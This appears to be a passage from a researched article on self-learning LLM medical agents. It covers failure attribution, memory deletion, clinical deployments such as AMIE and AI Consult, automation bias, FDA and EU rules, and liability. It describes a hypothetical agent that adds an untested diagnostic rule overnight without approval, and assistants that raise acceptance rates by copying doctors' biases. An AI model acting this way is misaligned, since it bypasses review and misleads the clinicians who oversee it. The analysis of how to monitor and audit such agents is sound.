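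*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best results yet for finding the faulty step in the same failures, but notes that every method is still markedly worse at this than at naming the agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes part of this gap to the fact that an agent may speak many times, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. The step matters more for an audit, because knowing that the neurologist agent was at fault doesn't identify which retrieved case or tool output misled it.

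Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, avoids arguments over the labels by using known errors. Its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). Developers of medical teams could do the same by deleting the jaw pain from a consultation that went well and checking whether their investigators, human or software, can find the deletion. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a good score would be a minimum requirement.

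### Patient data in the memory

Unlike Rule 57, which came from a simulated patient, DxEvolve's lessons come from real patients, who may ask a hospital to delete their data. Auditors, however, want to keep every version of every entry. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that does this by hiding retired entries from ordinary searches and keeping them for audit. This helps investigators but leaves the patient's data in the system.

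Deleting the original entry isn't enough either. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, gave an agent invented private codes, let the software summarize the agent's memory, and then deleted the messages containing the codes. A single direct question recovered the code in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200 built from unfamiliar templates. Agents that had never received the codes produced none of them. The summaries had copied the messages word for word, which explains the result. In a further test, only the code's parts remained, in separate entries with a rule for joining them, and three LLMs still reconstructed the code 62% to 99% of the time. Similarly, if a hospital deleted a patient's HIV diagnosis but left her drug list, an agent could infer the diagnosis from the drugs.

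Recovery fell to zero when the software also removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) likewise argues that deletion must cover everything derived from the deleted content, which requires a record of where each message came from. A hospital can thus find a patient's remaining data using the same links that an investigator uses to find whatever was derived from a bad rule. These links don't reach copies outside the memory's entries. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) lists unused database pages and backups among the places where deleted text survives. It also found that one version of mem0, a widely known memory tool, writes the old text of a deleted memory into its history table.

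Hospitals can reduce the conflict by keeping patient details out of the audit log. The log could hold a reference number for each consultation, while the details stay in the patient's medical record under its own rules on access and retention. *Forget the Lineage* proposes cryptographic erasure, in which software encrypts data and later destroys the key, so that even forgotten backups become unreadable. After erasure, an investigator could still see that a rule came from consultation 8,314, when it entered the memory and who approved it, but could no longer check whether the consultation justified the rule.

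The hospital must then decide what to do with the rule. If the rule drew on 30 patients, the agent can rewrite it using data from the other 29. If it drew on only one, the hospital could keep it only if it has independent support, such as a guideline, and its wording doesn't identify the patient. For example, "Consider lead poisoning in a 41-year-old who restores stained glass" could identify someone in a small town even with her name removed, while "Ask about lead exposure in adults with unexplained stomach pain" would not.

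## What has happened when such systems met real patients?

The agent with the blister rule is a made-up example, and few agents that learn from their own cases have reached a clinic. Most of the systems that have helped with real patients either don't change or change only when staff update them. At an eye clinic in Beijing, for example, people seem to have made all the improvements to the system.

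Researchers from Tsinghua University and Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital have used the AI-Agent Augmented Tsinghua Eye Clinic (AI-TEC) in consultations since November 2025, according to Parker (2026), in *Chinese Clinic Uses AI on Real Ophthalmology Patients*. Five types of agent follow each patient:

1. Before the visit, an intake agent organises the patient's symptoms and history.
2. A triage agent sets priorities and schedules examinations.
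3. A diagnostic agent combines the information about the patient's eyes.
4. A decision agent gives the ophthalmologist material for choosing what to do.
5. A follow-up agent helps with patient education and care after the visit.

Ophthalmologists take part throughout and keep the clinical judgement.

At first the system was rather bad at recognising diseases such as glaucoma in eye scans. Nield (2026), in *China Just Let AI Run an Eye Clinic. Here's What Happened*, reports that it improved significantly, reaching an AUROC above 0.93, after ophthalmologists supplied 1,426 good images with correct labels. These helped more than the original training set of almost 27,000 images, which were poorer and less completely labelled.

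AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the Toronto kidney study. Pick one diseased eye and one healthy eye at random, and let $S$ be the score that the software gives each:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{diseased}} > S_{\text{healthy}})$$

An AUROC of 0.93 doesn't mean that 93% of diagnoses are right. If the scores of diseased and healthy eyes follow bell curves of equal width, the clinic could choose a cutoff that detects 85% of diseased eyes and clears 85% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the disease, the software would correctly flag about 43 and wrongly flag about 143, so fewer than a quarter of those flagged would have the disease.

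Staff used AI-TEC often at first, but five months in, they used it in only 41 of the month's 1,113 examinations (3.7%). The researchers then reduced the clicks and typing it required, and the next month staff used it in 259 of 1,126 examinations (23%). Parker points out that this comparison alone can't show that the simpler design caused the whole increase. One month is also too short to tell whether use will fall again.

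Speed was also a problem at Shanghai's East Hospital, where some doctors were reluctant to use an LLM called Med-Go because it could take 20 to 40 seconds to respond, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026). Low use makes any benefit very hard to detect. If a tool raised diagnostic accuracy by ten percentage points when doctors used it, but they used it in only 3.7% of examinations, the clinic's overall accuracy would rise by less than half a percentage point.

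Nield describes ophthalmologists choosing the images and researchers changing the software, and mentions neither automatic updates nor lessons from Agent Hospital's simulated patients. The researchers want clinicians' feedback to reach the system quickly instead of weeks later, but people would still make the improvements. The researchers also argue that such a clinic should be judged by whether it improves patients' health, which an AUROC can't measure.

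### Did Tsinghua open a hospital run by AI?

Tsinghua does not have a hospital where machines treat patients by themselves, though headlines such as MedBound Times' *China Unveils World's First Fully AI-Powered Hospital* suggest it does. The confusion comes from two projects with almost the same name.

Agent Hospital, from 2024, is only a simulation, according to *AIR Creates a Virtual Hospital, Enabling AI Doctors to Self-Evolve* (2024), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. MedBound Times also calls it virtual, and *AI Agent Doctors Score 93% in Diagnostics at China's Virtual Hospital* states that it treats no real patients.

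The Tsinghua AI Agent Hospital, which the university inaugurated on April 26, 2025, involves real patients, but human doctors treat them. Tsinghua University (2025) announced pilots at Changgung hospital and its online service, starting with general practice, ophthalmology, radiology and respiratory medicine, and said the agents would assist doctors. In June 2025, the institute launched Agent Hospital 1, an online platform with 42 doctor agents. Patients can use it to organise their records and find the right department, and doctors can use it for advice. Physicians make the final decision, according to *AI Healthcare Solutions Make Progress, but Caution Urged* (Wei, 2025).

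By February 2026, the system was being trialled in six hospitals in Beijing and two in Guangxi, a region in southern China, and the institute had opened it to the general public. *Tsinghua's AI healthcare system test bridges hope and caution amid global scrutiny* (Wei, 2026) quotes an 80-year-old user who liked how it organised her medical history but wondered who would be liable if its advice harmed her. A month later, an international group of experts published a consensus on what an "AI hospital" is, describing it as an ideal that nobody has fully achieved (Global Times, *From cure to care*, 2026).

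### Assistants that learn from their doctors

The Tsinghua project has nevertheless put agents that trained on simulated patients into real consultations. The newspaper Beijing Daily (北京日报) reports in *已开设26个科室，清华AI医院越来越“聪明”* (2026) that doctor agents treat simulated patients, who number more than a million, in a virtual hospital with 26 departments where time runs 100 times as fast as in reality. The trained agents then become the first version of personal assistants for doctors at Changgung.

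While the patient talks, the assistant writes up the history and suggests tests, a diagnosis and treatment. It reportedly learns more of the doctor's clinical reasoning, ways of speaking and habits with each consultation. More than 40 doctors use it, in departments including neurology, respiratory medicine and endocrinology. One neurologist has used it with more than 1,400 patients.

If that description is accurate, these assistants are self-evolving agents in use with real patients. The university reports that doctors work 30% more efficiently than before, and that once an assistant has helped with 200 cases, its doctor accepts more than 90% of its suggestions. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, and the acceptance rate is a poor measure of an agent that learns to copy its user. Suppose a neurologist is too quick to blame dizziness in older people on the inner ear. An assistant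 that picks up this habit will suggest the same diagnosis, and the neurologist will accept it. That raises the acceptance rate without making a patient whose dizziness is caused by a stroke any more likely to get the right diagnosis.

Personal assistants also require more validation. If 40 assistants each learn from a different doctor, they soon become 40 different agents, and a good test result for one is weak evidence that the others are reliable. Independent specialists could review a sample of consultations from each assistant, including suggestions that the doctor accepted. Beijing Daily reports no such review. The system is still in limited testing, and its rules don't allow the AI to make medical decisions by itself.

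### AMIE with 100 patients in Boston

Google's AMIE was tested more carefully, as a fixed system. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent appointment at a primary care practice in Boston. AMIE took each patient's history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor, or sometimes a nurse practitioner, received the transcript and a summary before the visit. The practice belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, whose old records supplied the cases for MIRA and DxEvolve.

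*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* is weak evidence about self-play, because the version of AMIE it tested ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro without any extra medical training, including training on practice consultations. Its developers had used experts' comments and conversations with simulated patients only to adjust its instructions.

A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen and had to step in if anyone was in immediate danger, the AI badly upset the patient, the conversation might lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. None of the 100 conversations met any of these conditions, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The AI could also have made mistakes that didn't lead to a stop, because the physician spoke to the patient straight afterwards and corrected any errors or hallucinations.

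The patients were also at fairly low risk. Triage staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. Patients had to have a single main complaint, speak English as their primary language and own a computer or similar device other than a phone. The study excluded people known to be pregnant and those with mental health complaints. It therefore included few of the kinds of patients AMIE had handled worst in earlier simulations, such as those with low English literacy.

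Eight weeks after the visit, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's chart. It was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%. Clinical evaluators also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the primary care providers, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the providers' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective.

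AMIE worked from a text conversation, while the providers could examine their patients. But the providers weren't working independently of AMIE, because each received its list of diagnoses before the visit. If a provider adopted a good suggestion from that list, the two lists would become more alike, and the suggestion could end up in the chart as the final diagnosis. AMIE's management plans allow a better comparison, since the providers never saw them.

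Providers said that AMIE helped them prepare, and patients viewed AI more favourably after using it. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved patients' care. It was designed to test whether such conversations are feasible and safe enough to study further, and the results suggest that they are.

### AI Consult in Kenya

The best evidence on patient outcomes comes from AI Consult, a much simpler tool than a self-evolving agent. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses it to check clinicians' notes in the background and point out possible mistakes. The tool runs on GPT-4o and never talks to patients, and accounts of it don't suggest that it learns from them.

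Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician, Njeri, who would have sent a child home if the tool hadn't warned her. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But patients' own reports after their visits did not differ statistically significantly between the two groups. The study team included staff of Penda and of OpenAI, which makes the underlying model.

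*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial with 103 clinical officers, who provide care at Penda's clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use AI Consult. The other 51 used the same record system with the tool switched off, according to ReachMD. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

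Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group, according to ReachMD, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and made better treatment plans, and antibiotic-related costs were lower. The clinicians kept full responsibility for every decision.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe. The trial did rule out a large increase in failures, but not a moderate one. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly

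$$0.002 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.022 \times 0.978}{4{,}845} + \frac{0.020 \times 0.980}{4{,}845}} \approx 0.002 \pm 0.006$$

or from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. The real interval should be somewhat wider, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The tool might therefore prevent almost a fifth of failures or add more than a third.

A much larger trial would be needed to settle the matter. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, each group would need

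$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.020 \times 0.980 + 0.018 \times 0.982)}{0.002^2} \approx 73{,}000$$

patients. This fits the estimate in Epocrates that detecting modest gains would take more than 100,000 patients.

Clinicians could make better decisions without their patients doing better, because many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold wastes money and encourages resistant bacteria, but the cold still clears up within 14 days. Some missed diagnoses do their damage much later, so a child like Njeri's patient could seem fine after two weeks even if the clinician had missed the problem. Neither case would count as a failure in the trial, so AI Consult may be more useful than the result suggests, but it could also cause harm that appears too late for the trial to detect.

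The randomised trials of insulin dosing also measured effects on patients, but over short periods and mainly through blood sugar. Penda's trial is still unusual in testing whether an LLM changes how patients fare in ordinary care. Its result gives developers a reason not to treat a higher score for clinical decisions as proof of better health.

### Can supervising doctors catch the mistakes?

All these systems rely on clinicians to catch bad advice. Clinicians do this less reliably because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong.

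In a controlled sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians were much less likely to choose a good treatment when the software wrongly listed it among those to avoid. These physicians were specialists working from a written case. A tired doctor in a busy clinic may well do worse, though the experiment didn't test that.

The effect matters more as agents improve. Let $e$ be the share of cases in which the agent gives wrong advice and $c$ the share of those errors that the doctor catches. The share of patients who receive wrong advice that nobody corrects is

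$$e\,(1 - c)$$

A hospital can't assume that a better agent makes its patients safer, because doctors may check the agent's work less carefully as they come to trust it. In a hypothetical example, an agent is wrong in 10% of cases and its doctor catches 60% of the errors, so 4% of patients are affected. The agent improves until it is wrong in only 5% of cases, but the doctor now trusts it and catches just 20% of the errors. The share of patients affected is $0.05 \times 0.8$, or still 4%.

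A self-evolving agent adds a further danger, because a doctor who has found it reliable for a year may check it least closely just after a bad update. Supervisors also have trouble spotting omissions. If the agent never asked a man with stomach pain about painkillers, its summary may look complete and give the doctor no wrong statement to correct.

Whether the doctor or the system gives an opinion first may also matter. AI Consult checks the clinician's written notes, so the clinician has usually formed a view by then. The Changgung assistants suggest a diagnosis while the patient is still talking, and doctors received AMIE's list before they saw the patient. None of these studies compared the two orders. A hospital could do so by asking half of its doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the agent's. It could then also count how often the advice led those doctors to correct a wrong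 diagnosis, and how often it led them to replace a right one with a wrong one.

The closest supervision takes too much physician time for routine use. In AMIE's study, one physician watched one conversation at a time, which saves no medical labour. A hospital that wanted to save time would have to supervise less, and the study's clean safety record might not hold if it did. Pressure to reduce supervision is likely to grow. Duan Tao, an obstetrician who heads East Hospital's medical AI centre, told China Daily that human involvement could eventually fall below 10% in some workflows.

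### Has any trial tested an agent that learns during care?

No published trial appears to have tested an agent that kept changing itself while it helped care for patients. The Changgung assistants come closest, since they reportedly learn from each consultation, but nobody has compared them with a control group.

These assistants would be good candidates for a trial. Every participating doctor could start with the same assistant, which would then be randomly assigned either to keep learning or to stay frozen. Specialists who didn't know which assistants were still learning would judge the diagnoses, using information from later visits where possible. If the learning assistants' suggestions became more popular with their doctors but no more accurate, the assistants would have learned little beyond the doctors' habits.

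Such a trial could use diagnostic errors as its main measure, because they are far more common than treatment failures in Penda's clinics. If learning reduced errors from 10% to 8.5%, a trial with about 5,800 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Forty doctors with 300 patients each would be enough to reach that number, but with only 20 doctors in each group, a few unusually good or bad diagnosticians could hide the effect. The trial would probably need more doctors or have to measure each doctor's accuracy beforehand.

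## What do regulators require of a system that learns after approval?

A hospital can study a learning assistant under close supervision, but a company usually needs a regulator's permission to sell one, and regulators normally authorise one particular version. The United States and the European Union both let a developer get some later changes approved in advance if it can describe them. This works for a model that a company retrains twice a year on more X-rays, but much less well for an agent if nobody can predict what it will learn from one day to the next.

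### When is diagnostic software a medical device?

The FDA regulates diagnostic software only if it counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The exemption has four conditions, which CITI Program summarises:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
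2. It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
3. It supports a clinician's decision and doesn't drive it.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis for each recommendation independently.

The FDA changed how it interprets these conditions in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the new guidance doesn't specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. Software that advises patients directly still generally counts as a device.

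The shingles agent might be exempt if it only read a doctor's typed notes and suggested a diagnosis with its reasons. Its developer could then let it add rules every night without asking the FDA. If it also analysed a photograph of the rash, it would be a device.

The fourth condition is awkward for LLM agents because their explanations often leave out factors that influenced their output. A doctor who never sees rule 57 can't judge whether it makes sense. But as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the condition concerns what the software is *intended* to let the doctor review. It doesn't settle what happens when an explanation meant to allow that review turns out to be incomplete.

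### Changes approved in advance

If the agent is a device, its developer must normally make a new submission to the FDA before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The main way to avoid this is a *predetermined change control plan*. The developer submits the plan with the original device, and if the FDA authorises both, the developer can make the planned changes without another submission. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA issued detailed guidance in December 2024 and a further final version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises this guidance.

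According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the developer can test. They must keep the device within its intended use. The guidance illustrates the limits with invented products, including these:

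| Software | Change its plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care alarm | Retraining to reduce false alarms while detecting nearly as many emergencies | Claiming to predict emergencies before they begin |
| Skin-lesion analysis | Using two more smartphones whose cameras meet the agreed standard | Using a thermal camera, or selling a version to patients |
| Feeding-tube check on X-rays | Retraining to detect more misplaced tubes | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

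The test protocol is the most demanding part of the plan. The developer must set the pass mark in advance and keep test data separate from training data. It should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one to guard against bio-creep, the gradual loss of performance over successive updates. If a change fails and the developer can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it must record the failure and leave the change out.

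The developer must also follow the protocol exactly. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to judge it against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. The company needs a new submission, even though the plan listed the retraining. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seek to have it seized.

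The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and what they all do together. If every rule in the agent's memory counted as a separate change, 412 rules would make

$$\frac{412 \times 411}{2} = 84{,}666$$

pairs to consider. A workable plan would have to define "adding a rule of this kind" as one change and test the memory as a whole.

The FDA's guidance covers devices whose software changes the model automatically. The agency says it will consider plans for these devices, preferably with firm limits on what can change. A plan can also let a device adapt differently at each hospital if the plan explains which local conditions justify this. That might allow assistants like those at Changgung, though learning one doctor's habits would be hard to defend as a local medical need.

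### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that is more relevant to self-evolving agents. The paper isn't guidance and doesn't change policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises that these devices can change through their prompts and retrieval strategies as well as their models. It raises several options for controlling changes, from a note in the company's own quality records to FDA authorisation before each change.

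The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices grades risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports some of its examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high risk, even though the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the grade.

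The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests one frozen version, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. This is a fair point about agents that change, but monitoring detects a harmful change only after patients have encountered it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that the FDA has long said it could make this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to do so. She also notes that current quality rules require new checks when a company changes a design, whereas generative AI can drift without any distinct change to trigger them.

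Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA proposes no separate framework for agents and warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments by the time of RAPS's *GenAI*, a report on the responses.

There is also little precedent. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two accounts may not conflict, because a device can be cleared before it goes on sale. According to Innolitics, UpDoc uses an LLM for conversation and a fixed protocol to determine care, so it is not a precedent for an agent that writes its own rules.

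### The European rules

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent assessor, called a notified body, must be involved before the product goes on sale. The AI Act then classes AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk. Four of its articles matter most for an agent that keeps learning:

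- **Article 15** requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into what the system learns.
- **Article 12** requires automatic logs throughout the system's life.
- **Article 14** requires that people can override or stop the system, and names automation bias as a danger they must understand.
- **Article 43** requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes to a learning system that the developer fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment.

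Article 15 applies directly to the blister rule, which can gain support from the agent's own wrong diagnoses. The logging duty may require developers and hospitals to keep logs for only six months, so an investigator who discovers a bad rule after a year could find that the logs for the first patients it affected no longer exist.

The Act originally applied these requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2, 2028 at the latest, so a developer needs to check the amended text before relying on either date. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

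### One rule, added overnight

The agent might add rule 57, the blister rule, to its memory overnight and use it with real patients the next morning. Whether that is lawful depends on what the developer arranged beforehand.

| Situation | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets all four conditions for exempt decision support | Unregulated by the FDA | Still a device, and high-risk under the AI Act |
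| An approved plan covers such rules, and this one passes the agreed tests | Permitted, with a record in the company's files | Not a substantial modification under the AI Act |
| No plan covers it, and it could significantly affect diagnosis | New submission | Probably a new assessment |
| A plan covers it, but the developer skipped the agreed tests | Probably a new submission | Probably loses the exemption |

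As described, rule 57 probably wouldn't qualify for advance approval in either place. A plan consisting only of "the agent will learn from its mistakes" would hardly describe a specific, testable change. The agent also tested the rule only on the case that produced it, but the FDA expects independent test data.

A narrower plan might work, such as letting the agent add rules once a month for telling apart ten named rashes in adults, provided that each new version detects both shingles and pemphigoid about as well as the original on patients whose data it has not used. Patients would then encounter only frozen releases. MedRSI's trial period for new tools is a step toward such a plan.

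One question the texts leave open is whether a new memory entry counts as a change to the device. The better argument is that a stored rule that changes diagnoses does the same job as retraining, so the regulator should treat it the same way. But the FDA's guidance on plans discusses changes to the AI *model*, and rule 57 doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer could argue that the agent has only stored more data, as a hospital's record system does every day. The FDA raises changes to retrieval in its discussion paper but doesn't decide how to regulate them.

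Article 43 of the EU AI Act exempts "pre-determined" changes to a system and its performance, but it doesn't specify how precisely a developer must describe them in advance. A description that covers only a category of future rules may or may not be specific enough. The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, has no matching exemption, so a change exempt under the AI Act may still have to go to the notified body.

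### Britain and China

Britain has no separate legal route for medical agents that keep learning. In 2023, its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing non-binding principles for change plans. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a pilot in which developers and officials work through problems that real AI products pose for existing rules. In October 2026, British and American regulators were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

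China is stricter about who makes clinical decisions. Its National Health Commission's 2022 rules for online care forbid AI from replacing the doctor or automatically generating prescriptions, which the treating doctor must write. An assistant that drafts a suggestion for a doctor at Changgung can comply with the prescribing rule, but one that renewed prescriptions online by itself could not. China's device regulator also requires manufacturers to register major software updates before releasing them.

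### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Utah allows what those Chinese rules forbid, but only for renewing prescriptions that a clinician has already written. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with the company Doctronic, under a programme that temporarily relaxes rules to let companies test new products. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the partnership the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about prescription renewals.

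The agreement runs for 12 months, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that it covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and that each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The state excluded high-risk drugs, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026). The system checks the patient's identity, looks for reasons the drug might now be unsafe, and passes uncertain cases to a clinician.

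Physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, and the AI may act without that review only later. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, the system starts at Level 2 and would move to Level 3 for this one narrow task.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first stage after five months. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and physicians would disagree with about 65. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish disagreements over an overdue blood test from those over a dangerous drug combination, which matter far more when deciding whether to end physician review.

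The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. The sample was small. Even if the physicians had found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could, by the rule of three, still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000 patients.

Utah's medical licensing officials say the pilot blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026), and the state's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the office in charge in April. In May, that office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health record. Without that record, an AI has to rely on what patients report and will miss any drug they forget to mention, just as the doctor agent missed the ibuprofen.

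Accounts of the pilot don't describe the AI as learning from its patients. If it did learn from them, 250 reviews would be much weaker grounds for letting it act alone, because they would cover different versions of the AI. A state could still grant a learning agent autonomy in stages, but it would have to return the agent to the first stage after each significant update.

### Who pays when a self-made change harms someone?

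Suppose the 80-year-old woman with pemphigoid suffers serious harm because the agent diagnosed shingles and her doctor signed the prescription after 40 seconds. She could blame the developer, the hospital or the doctor, and a court could divide responsibility among them.

The case against the developer is that it built the process that produced rule 57, chose to let rules take effect without human approval, and chose a test that couldn't reveal the rule's flaw. It can also spread the cost of injuries across all its customers, which a single doctor can't do. The EU's new Product Liability Directive supports this view. It treats software as a product, and courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. An injured person needn't prove negligence. The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

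American law is less settled. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal premarket approval, the FDA's most rigorous route, blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. Devices that the FDA clears because they resemble existing ones generally don't get that protection. Even with premarket approval, a developer would struggle to argue that the FDA had approved rule 57 if the agent wrote it outside an authorised plan.

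The hospital is most responsible if it controlled the learning, for example, if it switched on overnight updates, supplied the cases and ignored a rise in wrong diagnoses that only it could see. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties. The article leaves unclear who made the modification when the agent changes itself using data from the hospital's patients. If the developer designed the update process and the hospital couldn't inspect it, holding the hospital responsible for every new rule the agent learns would be harsh.

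The doctor examined the woman and could see blisters on both sides of her body, which gave the doctor a chance to stop the mistake that the developer and the hospital's managers didn't have. Courts generally judge negligence by what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, and signing after 40 seconds looks careless. Doctors would also have less reason to check if they bore no responsibility. But a doctor can't review 412 rules between patients, and may not know that the agent changed last night. Holding the doctor liable for every error would use human oversight to shield the company from liability.

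The developer seems to deserve the largest share of the blame for rule 57, because it could have prevented the error for every patient by testing the rule on other people with blisters. The doctor would deserve more blame if the agent had displayed the rule and the doctor had ignored the obvious mismatch. The hospital would deserve more if it had received earlier complaints and left the rule in place.

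The woman may still have trouble proving any of this, because the developer or the hospital holds the log that connects her diagnosis to the rule. Under the new EU directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. Without a usable record of its agent's changes, a developer could therefore have more trouble both finding the fault and defending itself.
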